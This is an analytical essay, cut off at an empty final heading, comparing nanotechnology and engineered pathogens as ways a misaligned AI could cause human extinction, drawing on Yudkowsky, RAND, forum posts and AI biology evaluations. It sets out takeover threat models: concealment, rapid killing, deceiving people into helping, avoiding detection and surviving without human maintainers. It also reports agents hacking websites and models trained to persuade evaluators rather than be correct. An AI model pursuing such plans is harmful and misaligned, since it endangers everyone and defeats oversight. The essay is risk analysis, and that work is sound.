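# Engineered pandemics compared with nanotechnology as a route to AI-caused human extinction

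## The two routes and the sudden victory they are meant to explain

People who argue that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction must explain both why an AI system would act against humanity and how it could physically kill everyone. Nanotechnology and engineered pandemics are two answers to the second question. On the nanotechnology route, an AI builds self-replicating machines with molecular precision, which both kill people and supply the AI with industry. On the pathogen route, it uses one or more engineered infectious diseases. Writers on AI risk often turn to the pathogen route when a reader finds the nanotechnology route hard to believe. The two may not be interchangeable, even though both end in human extinction, because the nanotechnology route describes a sudden victory, meaning an AI takeover completed before people can recognise it and respond, and an epidemic is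 a different sort of event.

The debate over whether AI could cause human extinction has recently spread beyond specialist forums. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed a departing colleague's warning and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Other estimates range from nearly zero to nearly certain. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, called all such numbers wild guesses in remarks collected in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. These estimates don't specify how AI would cause extinction.

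### Three terms

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not accept. It need not be malicious. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey that grew out of a summit of governments, describes two ways in which misalignment arises. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Such an error is harmless in a game, but the worry is about systems with far more ability and access. Bengio and colleagues report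 that experts disagree sharply about whether extinction is a plausible result of losing control of AI. In February 2026 they judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. Misaligned agents have since tried to hack government websites and outside companies, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). These attempts are a long way from killing anyone, but they mean that harmful action outside the laboratory is no longer hypothetical.

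Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program does not qualify because it is superior only at chess. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, mentions a stronger definition, in which the system surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for any attack scenario, since an AI that outthinks every individual scientist could still face many thousands of them working together, backed by laboratories and armies. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that an AI would need only the abilities that matter for a takeover, which he calls crucial capabilities, such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare. An AI could therefore fall short of both definitions and still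 be dangerous, if it excelled at one of these and was mediocre at much else.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in power large enough to let its holder control the world against all opposition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its standard definition. The holder need not be an AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a school of thought that expects the first state or company with a controllable superintelligence to gain such a lead and easily disarm its rivals. The size of the lead required can also change. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. It adds that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to withstand later attacks as well as deliver the first one. Sotala proposes a separate term for the lower threshold, "major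 strategic advantage", which means enough power to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths, whether or not the AI takes control.

### The nanotechnology example as a lower bound

The best-known statement of the nanotechnology route is point 2 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022), posted to the forum LessWrong that June. The post is a long numbered list of his reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI able to do most of what human minds can do), to kill everyone. In point 2, Yudkowsky argues that a mind with enough cognitive power and a moderate-capacity channel for affecting the world would have little difficulty reaching overwhelming power "independent of human infrastructure".

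Each part of that sentence matters. The channel can be modest, and his example is internet access. The AI starts without an army or a factory and gains power through what it can work out and whom it can persuade. That power does not depend on human industry, so once the process is complete, the AI no longer needs the people who ran its power stations. Readers tend to remember the killing and forget this independence, which allows the AI to go on existing afterwards.

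His example is nanotechnology. In the story, an AI arranges to have molecular machines built. The machines copy themselves from common materials, spread around the world unnoticed, and kill every human being at a set moment.

Yudkowsky writes that losing a conflict with such a mind looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". He calls this story his lower-bound model, meaning that an AI could do at least this well, and does not offer it as a forecast of what an AI would do. Similarly, a weak chess player who notices that a grandmaster has a forced win in five moves cannot predict the grandmaster's next move, but can be confident that the grandmaster will do no worse than win in five. Yudkowsky reasons that if a human can think of one plan that would kill everyone, a much more capable mind has that plan available too, along with others that no human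 has thought of, and will choose whichever suits it best. Later in the list, he compares the situation to showing people of the thirteenth century the design of an air conditioner, which they could study and still not understand why cold air comes out.

There is a second floor underneath the first, and this one concerns physics. He chose nanotechnology, he explains, because of fairly detailed published analysis of what molecular machines could do at a minimum, and he considers that minimum sufficient for his purpose. (Whether such machines are feasible remains in dispute.)

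If we read the passage as a lower bound, a flaw in one detail of the story does not refute point 2, since a defender can answer that a better mind would find a better plan. But a lower bound has to rest on a plan that would work. In the chess case, if the weak player has miscounted, the supposed five-move win sets no bound. Likewise, if the molecular machines could not do what the story requires, the story sets no bound, leaving only a general expectation that a sufficiently capable mind would find some way. That expectation might be correct, but it would no longer have a worked example to support it.

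An engineered pandemic can replace nanotechnology as the argument's lower bound on what an AI could do, and it relies on undisputed science. But even if an AI could cause one, the pandemic might achieve less than nanotechnology would. It might kill a great many people but not everyone, kill everyone too slowly to count as sudden, or leave the AI with no industry at the end.

Suddenness also matters to the argument because Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from humanity having to get a dangerously capable AI right on the first attempt. A failure would kill the people who could otherwise learn from it. If people could see a takeover coming and fight it, and some of them survived, they could still learn something.

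### Killing most people, killing everyone, winning control

Discussions of AI catastrophe often conflate three outcomes: most people die, everyone dies, or an AI wins control of the world. The popular word "doom" covers all three. Axios notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The academic literature is not much more precise. Amadori and colleagues use "extinction doctrine" for a family of views that includes scenarios in which humanity survives, either after a collapse or under permanent subjugation. They acknowledge the mismatch but argue that the label is justified because extinction is the most common prediction in the family and the other outcomes are of similar magnitude and just as irrevocable. That is a reasonable defence for someone deciding how much to worry, but it does not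 help explain how an AI could bring about each outcome, because a method sufficient for one may fall well short of another.

A catastrophe that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would not be extinction. About 80 million people would survive, close to the population of Germany. They would probably differ from the people who died, because survivors of any disaster are disproportionately those who were hard to reach.

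Human extinction and AI control of the world can also happen separately. An AI could kill everyone and then stop working when the electricity failed, leaving nobody in control. An AI that commanded the world's weapons and communications could also rule over living humans indefinitely, and Amadori and colleagues include this kind of subjugation under extinction.

Sotala describes a scenario, which he calls the wars of the desperate AIs, in which AIs cause mass death without gaining control. Several AIs exist, none of them very powerful, and each has reason to expect that a stronger rival will soon act. Each therefore attacks early despite poor odds, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them. In another of his scenarios, an AI gains control without having to kill anyone. A large company follows the advice of its strategy AI, which keeps proving right, and the company grows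 until it dominates the world, with the AI effectively in charge.

A disaster short of extinction might still weaken institutions so badly that a later AI project does more damage than it otherwise could. Sotala discusses this danger under the heading of global turbulence. Humanity could therefore remain in danger after a plague that left hundreds of millions alive. But the AI would not yet have won, so the plague alone would fall well short of the sudden victory that the theory describes.

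The distinctions don't arise in the nanotechnology story, because the same machines reach every person, act at one moment, and already serve as the AI's industrial base. Yudkowsky means "everyone" literally. Earlier in the same list he writes that if there are any survivors, alignment has been solved, and that he would gladly accept a powerful AI with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, a disease that killed nine people in ten would not be what he predicts.

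### Why a pandemic is the conventional alternative

Engineered disease is the conventional substitute for nanotechnology because it is easy to imagine and requires no new physics. Pathogens already copy themselves and spread from person to person without anyone building a delivery system. The Black Death of the fourteenth century and the pandemic of 1918 each killed tens of millions of people. A sceptic who doubts that self-replicating molecular machines are possible cannot raise the same doubt about epidemics, and has to argue instead about how many people would die and how fast.

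Biological weapons also appear on nearly every list of what advanced AI might make possible. Amadori and colleagues place them among the nearer-term possibilities and note that AI companies already treat them as a red line in their voluntary safety commitments. Much of that concern is about people using AI as a tool. A misaligned AI attacking on its own behalf would differ from a terrorist group because it would have plans for the world afterwards and would need some means of carrying them out.

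Biotechnology and nanotechnology have been discussed together as dangers since at least April 2000, when the magazine *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Its author, Bill Joy, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He named three dangers (robots, engineered organisms and nanobots) and grouped them because they can all self-replicate. "A bomb is blown up only once", he wrote, but one self-replicating thing can become many. A small release can therefore do damage far out of proportion to the resources behind it, and the main requirement is knowledge rather than the rare materials and large facilities that earlier weapons of mass destruction required.

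Joy also compared the state of the two sciences at the time. He described genetic engineering as "already very far along"; more than half of the world's soybeans carried genes from other organisms. A popular book by the engineer Eric Drexler had won him over to nanotechnology in the 1980s, but conversations with physicists then persuaded him that it might never work. News of progress in molecular electronics changed his mind again in 1999, and he thought the decisive breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years. That period has passed without the breakthrough, while biology has kept advancing, so the reason for preferring the disease story has grown stronger.

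Joy's pairing of engineered plague with nanotechnology does not settle whether the two would serve an AI equally well, nor did he intend it to. He feared a plague caused by a person, a government or an accident. His nanotechnological disaster was "gray goo", replicators that escape from a laboratory and consume the living world. Either disaster could happen without leaving a victor. The intelligent robots in his essay displace humanity mainly by out-competing it, not by a sudden strike. When Joy does consider a deliberate attacker, he says that releasing a destructive nanotechnological device need not be suicidal, because its makers could build it to destroy selectively.

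An AI that chose disease would need it to do what the machines do in Yudkowsky's story. The most obvious difficulty is killing almost everyone. The share of a population that an epidemic kills is the attack rate (the share ever infected) multiplied by the infection fatality rate (the share of infected people who die of the infection). Both would have to be extremely close to 100%, on remote islands as well as in cities, to leave fewer survivors than a minimum viable population, the smallest group from which a species could recover. Disease is also slower than the machines, which strike within a second. An infection takes time to spread from person to person and to kill, and people can use that time to defend themselves. Sotala points out that no fixed level of skill in biological attack counts as dangerous, because the danger depends on how good the world's biological defence is. An AI might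 try to weaken that defence beforehand or keep people from using it.

In the disease scenario, it is easiest to overlook how the AI itself would survive. A plague would not infect computers, but they need electricity, spare parts and repair, all of which people provide. An AI that killed everyone with a plague would lose the people who maintain it, unless it already had a robotic infrastructure, meaning machines able to run power, mining, manufacturing and repair without human labour.

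## What a sudden victory requires, and how nanotechnology and pathogens compare

To win suddenly, an AI would need a deadly weapon, but it would also have to prepare unseen and survive afterwards. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a post on an online forum, lists five properties that the AI's means of attack would need: concealment until the strike, rapid elimination of everyone, independence from humans, fast construction, and a gain in computing power. The post describes nanotechnology as the best candidate for providing all five, and uses the list to explain why accounts of AI-caused extinction so often depend on it.

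### Why an attacker would need each property

Concealment matters because an AI is most vulnerable while it is still building. If it built a conventional robot industry, people would see the mines, factories and power stations and could attack them before the AI had finished. They might not notice microscopic machines until the AI used them to attack.

An AI trying to kill everyone would have reason to do it quickly, because survivors could fight back. The post describes a hypothetical AI that runs in a few data centres. People could stop it with air strikes, sabotage, shutdown codes or a power cut. If the attack took even a day to kill everyone, someone might have time to do one of these things.

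A sudden victory requires an AI to be independent of humans, because it cannot run without electricity. If a war destroyed the power grid, some people would survive, though badly, but the AI would not unless it had its own machines to generate power and make repairs.

Building nanotechnology quickly would let an AI keep its lead. According to the author, an AI could develop the first molecular machines in a few weeks, and they could begin copying themselves within days. A project that took years would give people many more chances to notice it and would let rival AIs catch up.

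The gain in computing power would make the lead permanent. The author expects computers built at the molecular scale to far outperform chips, so an AI that moved onto them would become much more intelligent than any competitor. It would also stop depending on data centres that people can find and destroy. The argument is somewhat circular, because the AI must be clever enough to design the first machines before it has the computers that would make it cleverer. The author accepts this and assumes an AI that is mildly superintelligent from the start.

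An attacker would not need all five equally. Any AI that means to outlive humanity needs independence. The author agrees, and calls infrastructure that works without people the core of every scenario in which an AI both kills everyone and takes over the planet. Concealment and speed are substitutes for strength, so an AI too powerful to attack could build openly and slowly, although its victory would then no longer be sudden. The computing gain is the least necessary, since an AI could do without it if its nearest rival was years behind or if it had already disabled its rivals.

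### The two routes side by side

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe the strike more fully in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In this version, almost everyone inhales at least one of the machines before a timer releases a poison. The exception is anyone who has spent the past month aboard a submarine, so even this version leaves a few people alive.

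Those survivors would hardly affect the outcome, because the same kind of machine could also build power plants and consume living things for raw material. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a calculation by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas in which replicators black out the sky in under three days. They call this a middling estimate and say the true figure could be three hours or thirty days. A submarine crew that surfaced a month later would find no food and nothing left to defend.

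The table compares the routes on each property. The nanotechnology column is based on proponents' descriptions of the machines, on the assumption that they would work.

| Property | Nanotechnology route | Pathogen route |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment until the strike | Yes. The machines could spread worldwide and harm nobody until a set moment. | In part. An outbreak can go unrecognised at first, but sick people reveal it before it has reached everyone. |
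| Rapid elimination | Yes. A timer lets the machines kill nearly everyone at once. | In part. A disease can kill on a very large scale, but people catch it and die at different times, and some may never catch it. |
| Independence from humans | Yes. The machines can also build and run industry. | No. A pathogen makes only more of itself, so the AI still needs people or robots to keep its computers running. |
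| Fast construction | Yes. The machines copy themselves, so their number grows exponentially. | In part. A pathogen also multiplies unaided, but the result is an epidemic and not an industry. |
| Gain in computing power | Yes, if molecular computers perform as their proponents expect. | No. An epidemic adds no computers, and it may kill the people who maintain the existing ones. |

The "in part" entries are matters of degree. A more capable attacker might conceal an outbreak for longer or make it spread faster, and a better-prepared world might catch it sooner. The two "no" entries are different, because a disease cannot do work such as running a power station. An AI could obtain independence and computing power by other means and use disease only for the killing. The post proposes a plan like this, in which the AI takes over a country and has to build a robot industry there before it attacks.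 The robots do most of what the molecular machines do in Yudkowsky's story.

A few thousand survivors would also matter more after a plague than after a nanotechnological strike, which would leave them facing an industry that doubles in size every few hours. A plague would give the AI no advantage except fewer enemies, and it would also kill the AI's technicians.

### Whether the machines could exist

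Every "yes" in the nanotechnology column depends on machines that nobody has built. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015), a brief review by a charity evaluator, separates several ideas that share the name nanotechnology. In the broad sense, nanotechnology means any control of matter at scales of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre), which is an ordinary field of research. Molecular nanotechnology, an idea from Drexler's popular book of 1986, would use tiny mobile assemblers to bond atoms into chosen patterns. Atomically precise manufacturing, which Drexler worked out in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), would instead take place inside a factory about the size of a desktop printer or larger. Arrays of molecular devices in the factory would guide reactive molecules into place and build objects from a data file. Those objects could include more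 such factories.

Drexler's factory proposal has the most detailed support, and he considers his analysis of mobile assemblers less certain. This is a problem for the nanotechnology route, which depends on machines that can fly, feed themselves and multiply in the open air. A factory might be able to build free-living replicators, and Drexler thinks runaway replicators are physically possible in principle if someone deliberately designs them, but building them would be an additional step that nobody has demonstrated.

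GiveWell found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible even in principle. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but it declined to treat them as a reliable guide to what such systems could eventually do and recommended experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. However, it gave the subject little space, and GiveWell suspected that its criticism applied more to mobile assemblers than to factories. Most of the people GiveWell interviewed found some form of the technology plausible. One interviewee, the physicist Richard Jones, doubted that anyone could use soft, protein-like machines to make hard ones, which is how Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to begin.

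The interviewees also thought that a sudden leap in dangerous capability was very unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless it came from a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a project was. A misaligned AI working in secret would be roughly that kind of project, so their view is less reassuring for this scenario.

#### The experimental record

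titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, examined how far the research had got. The title borrows Yudkowsky's phrase for the machines in *AGI ruin*. titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, works on nanoscale simulations but claims no special expertise in this corner of the field.

The closest thing to a serious attempt was a collaboration that Freitas and Ralph Merkle led from the early 2000s. They wanted to build with diamond by mechanosynthesis, which means using mechanical force to position reactive molecules instead of letting them collide at random in a liquid or gas. They hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030.

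One of their papers simulated the most basic operation, in which a tool carries a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface, bonds them to it and withdraws. The hard part is releasing the atoms. The tool can't grip and release them at nanometre scale, so it holds them by a chemical bond. Once they touch the surface, they are bonded to both the surface and the tool, and pulling them back off the surface takes less energy than leaving them there. In the simulations, the better of two tool designs failed to release the atoms 80% of the time. A later paper by the group reported success every time with a more advanced simulation, a result that titotal found hard to believe.

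Only one experimental team, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It gave up on diamond after ten months because the surface is extremely difficult to image, and an image is needed to check whether an atom has landed in the right place. The team moved to silicon and made a mechanically operated atomic-scale switch. titotal found little work on the diamond approach after 2013 and guessed that, at the current rate, molecular manufacturing would take at least another 60 years, if it ever arrived.

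An AI need not work at the current rate, but titotal anticipated this objection in the post and argued that much of the delay comes from things that thinking cannot speed up. High-quality simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer, and experimenters have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last attempt failed. An AI could automate a laboratory, but it would have to build that laboratory without nanotechnology, and people might notice. This argument is good for an AI somewhat better than today's scientists but less persuasive for a superintelligence, because titotal considered only roughly the next decade and assumed no rapid growth in AI capability. A patient AI that could stay hidden might also be willing to wait a few months.

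#### The objection from chemistry

The blogger bhauth makes a more fundamental objection in *Grey goo is unlikely* (2023), based on what chemistry permits rather than the pace of research. A self-replicating machine has to control which reactions take place inside it. This requires catalysts that bind one kind of molecule but not others, and that change shape as they work. Such catalysts are flexible organic molecules that work best in water at moderate temperatures. At those temperatures, they shake too violently for a rigid arm to use them to place atoms the way a 3D printer places plastic. Building with diamond would require a hard vacuum and ingredients reactive enough to destroy the catalysts.

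According to bhauth, a designer who solved each of these problems would end up with a machine containing enzymes, amino acids and something like a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins). The designer would have reinvented the living cell, and any remaining rigid machinery would be redundant.

One unconvinced reader pointed to simulated tools for placing carbon atoms, which look nothing like enzymes, but bhauth replied that those tools need a vacuum that a cell-sized machine could not maintain. Another reader thought that whether "dry" machines could outcompete living cells was the wrong test, because an AI could combine the two. It could use "wet" biological machinery to multiply and gather material, and dry machinery to make products that biology can't, such as powerful computers. The dry machinery could be worth building despite its expense if its products were valuable enough,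 as is the case with chip factories.

Combining wet and dry machinery is a strong reply, but it works for only half of the nanotechnology route. Dry machinery in a protected chamber might give an AI industry and computing power, but it could not also drift through the open air and enter people's lungs, so the AI would still need another way to kill everyone at once. bhauth's post still allows that a superintelligent AI might have plausible ways to kill most of humanity, and in a later exchange bhauth called artificial pathogens a major concern.

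#### Living cells as evidence

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that programmable, self-replicating machinery at the molecular scale must be possible because every living thing contains it. An alga about a thousandth of a millimetre wide runs on sunlight and can copy itself in less than a day. Its ribosomes follow genetic instructions and can assemble an enormous variety of proteins, and proteins can produce harder materials such as bone and wood.

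They then argue that engineers could do much better than evolution has. Natural selection favours changes that help an organism straight away, so it rarely finds designs that are useless until complete. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are known to have evolved only three times, all at the molecular scale. Evolution also builds mainly with protein, whose folded shape depends on forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have already surpassed biology in other areas, such as flight, where aircraft carry loads ten thousand times heavier than any bird can.

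The first part of this argument is sound, and bhauth would not dispute it. But cells prove only that wet machines made largely of protein can replicate, not that dry, diamond-hard ones can. The comparison of materials is also less one-sided than it looks, because a protein's chain has strong bonds along its length, as Yudkowsky and Soares note, and only its folding relies on weak ones. If bhauth is right about catalysts, the flexibility that comes from those weak bonds is part of what makes enzymes work, and a stiffer material would make a worse catalyst.

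The deepest disagreement is about how much thinking can achieve without experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the remaining engineering as mostly a cognitive challenge and do not expect the testing phase to be long, while titotal expects testing to determine how fast the work can go. Nobody can settle this by examining human research, because all of it was done without a superintelligence. The specific machines in the story are much further from demonstration than the phrase "fairly detailed published analysis" might suggest to someone outside the field, but no one has shown them to be impossible.

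Yudkowsky and Soares add that their book's argument does not depend on nanotechnology. They deliberately left it out of the takeover scenario in the book's second part, and they believe humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if it had no technology that let it win immediately. They may be right, but such a victory need not be sudden.

### Where biotechnology becomes nanotechnology

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that biotechnology and nanotechnology form a continuum, although most of the discussion so far has treated them as separate. People might call a given molecular machine biotechnology, nanotechnology or something in between, depending on its size, how closely it resembles anything in nature, and whether it needs water to function. An AI that began by redesigning proteins and ended with machines of iron or diamond would not cross a clear line between the two.

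If so, one could object that the table compares two ends of a single scale and leaves out the middle. Perhaps an AI could engineer organisms that, for example, produce fuel, grow building materials or act together on a signal. The forum post classes such organisms as a variation of nanotechnology. Its author thinks they could supply most of the five properties but not the computing gain, because an AI's computations cannot move into living tissue.

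The post offers no argument for that last claim, which may be too strong. Brains are living tissue, and bhauth observes that they use less energy than semiconductor computers for many tasks. But nobody knows how to run an AI system like today's on cells, so at present an AI couldn't rely on cell-based computers any more than on computers made of diamond rods.

At the pathogen end of the continuum, an engineered disease that resembles natural ones has known epidemics as evidence that it could work, but it can do only what diseases do. Each ability the AI adds, such as striking everyone at the same moment or building something useful afterwards, makes the design less like anything in nature and leaves less evidence that it would work. An engineered organism that could do everything Yudkowsky's machines do would be a form of nanotechnology, and a sceptic could doubt it for many of the same reasons.

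The important strategic distinction is therefore between technologies that only kill and those that also build. The claim that "the AI could just use biology" could mean either. It is plausible when it refers to something that only kills, but the strategic power it implies would require something that can also build.

### The conjunction argument

Many people assign a low probability to superintelligence and a low probability to nanotechnology, and the post's author suggests that much scepticism about AI risk comes from combining the two. A story that requires both can't be more probable than one that requires superintelligence alone. In symbols, if S stands for "a misaligned superintelligence exists" and N for "nanotechnology of the required kind is available to it",

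P(S and N) = P(S) × P(N given S).

The second factor is at most 1, so the product is at most P(S). For illustration, if P(S) is 40% and P(N given S) is 25%, the story with both has a probability of 10%, a quarter of the figure for superintelligence alone.

The second factor in this calculation has to be the probability of nanotechnology in a world that already contains a superintelligence, not its probability in general. Someone might give human researchers only a 5% chance of achieving it this century and still think that a superintelligence would have a 25% chance. Multiplying 40% by 5% gives 2%, which is far too low, since that person's own beliefs imply 10%. Even so, both estimates fall short of certainty, so replacing nanotechnology with a better-established technology removes a real source of doubt.

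The forum post also removes superintelligence, imagining a world in which neither vastly superhuman minds nor molecular machines are possible. Many readers already believe they live in such a world, so an argument that works there doesn't require them to change their minds about either technology first.

But the more probable weapon may achieve less. The table below continues the example, and all its figures are invented. "Available" means that the AI could build and use the weapon. The final step requires a sudden victory that leaves the AI able to keep operating afterwards.

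| Invented probabilities | Nanotechnology route | Pathogen route |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned superintelligence exists | 40% | 40% |
| The means is available, given the line above | 25% | 80% |
| A sudden victory would follow if the AI used it, given both lines above | 90% | 5% |
| All three together | 9% | 1.6% |

After the first two lines of the table, the pathogen route is more than three times as probable as the nanotechnology route, at 32% against 10%. After the third line, it is less than a fifth as probable. If everything else in the table stayed the same, the pathogen route would come out ahead if its chance of producing a sudden victory exceeded about 28%, or if the availability of nanotechnology were put below about 4.4%, as plenty of chemists might do. These numbers are not evidence, but they show where the two sides would have to disagree. Someone who switches from nanotechnology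 to disease to sound more credible can't combine the 80% from the pathogen column with the 90% from the nanotechnology column.

The two columns leave out methods nobody has thought of, so a sudden victory would still be possible even if nanotechnology were shown to be unworkable. It should seem somewhat less likely, though, because if the best-analysed method fails, we should be less confident that an unknown one would succeed.

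### How close present AI is to the biological route

Nobody can experiment on a superintelligence, so the available evidence is about how much present AI systems help people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five tasks representing part of the practical work of virology. Half had only the internet, while the other half also had large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

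The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The group with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further on most of them. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

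The trial could easily have missed a real benefit on the main measure. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work proved much harder than they or the experts they consulted had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also practised separate skills, with materials and equipment already in place, rather than carrying out a whole project. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they learned more from watching laboratory work than from reading about it. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do.

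Developers' own assessments cover newer systems and more expert users. Anthropic has one threshold, CB-1, for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and another, CB-2, for help with novel ones. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's public evidence, describes CB-2 as the point at which a well-resourced team could use a model to replace the extremely specialised expertise that a novel weapon requires.

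Anthropic treated its strongest models of 2026 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that none had reached CB-2. In June, it said in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, and that it thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. By August it had updated the CB-2 threshold, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so judgements from before and after the change may not be strictly comparable. In September, it again placed a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, above CB-1 and below CB-2, explaining in that model's *System Card* (2026) that persistent weaknesses limit the model's ability to stand in for scarce human experts.

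The newest case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November only to approved organisations. The general-use version, Claude Fable 5.2, is the same underlying model with what Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the evaluations in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed CB-2. Graders estimated that the work expert teams produced with it would otherwise have taken them 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overrate the novelty of minor variations on existing work. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not said what result would count as crossing the threshold. Without that, outsiders can see scores rising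 from one model to the next but can't tell how close the models are to the threshold.

Misuse is already a practical concern. Anthropic says it blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026).

For the pathogen route, the novice trial is the weaker of the two kinds of evidence. Hong and colleagues measured how much beginners gain from written advice, which depends as much on the beginner as on the AI. Some participants did not know what to ask or could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. A superintelligence would not have to rely on such people. It could recruit experienced scientists, deceive them about the purpose of their work, replace a clumsy human partner, or direct automated equipment. Disappointing scores for novices therefore do not show the limits of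 what a superintelligence could do, and high scores would not have shown that any AI could create a disease capable of killing everyone.

In the trial, knowing what to do was not enough, because someone still had to do the work by hand, and most people failed. An AI without bodies of its own would face the same obstacle, so it would need skilled people or capable robots to do the work. Superior intelligence might make either easier to get, but the AI would still need one or the other.

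CB-2 is closer to the relevant ability because it concerns original design and the replacement of experts. But it still assumes a human team that wants a weapon and uses the AI as a tool. A model could cross this threshold by helping such a team make a new weapon that killed thousands of people, and we would learn very little from that about whether an AI acting for itself could kill eight billion.

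## Whether disease could kill everyone

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The paper is one of the most direct attempts to find out whether an AI could kill every human being. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started with a hypothesis and tried to disprove it.

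### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the scientist on the team, gives their hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. He and his colleagues thought that people were too adaptable, numerous and scattered for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. A single convincing scenario would have refuted the hypothesis. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and deliberate damage to the climate, asking only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

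Nuclear weapons did not meet the test, because the team expected some people to survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads. Deliberately heating the planet came closest to refuting the hypothesis, although the team could not say what an AI would contribute to the heating.

In the article, Vermeer says the team judged pandemics to be a plausible extinction threat, and that a combination of pathogens could probably be made almost 100% lethal. The report is more guarded. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes it at length, the team could not determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out. The report's wording is the safer guide. Failing to rule out the pathogen route gives it only weak support, because it is hard to rule out anything about future technology, but the finding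 counts for more because the team had expected to dismiss the threat.

The main limitation the team found was that communities would isolate themselves from a disease that threatened the whole species, so the AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them by some other means.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four capabilities to cause extinction by any of the three methods:

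- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers

An AI that lacked any one of the four would fail, in their view. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

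Two items on RAND's list, avoiding detection and managing without people, are also among the five properties that would make a weapon suitable for a sudden victory. The list omits speed because the team was asking about extinction at any pace. An AI that used a pathogen would need to manage without people during the killing as well as afterwards, because somebody or something would have to hunt down the communities the disease missed, and the team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to have shut down by then.

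The first capability, having extinction as an objective, doesn't require an AI to want extinction for its own sake. A misaligned AI might kill people only because they were in its way, but if its plan required everyone to die, it would have that objective. RAND rules out extinction by accident, which seems right for disease, because the last survivors would be the people an epidemic is least likely to reach on its own.

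*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, from a campaign group, objects that an AI need not kill everyone directly if it can first take control, a scenario that involves a longer conflict. An August 2026 RAND report on AI-enabled biological weapons calls the risk potentially catastrophic but manageable, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

### The arithmetic of survivors

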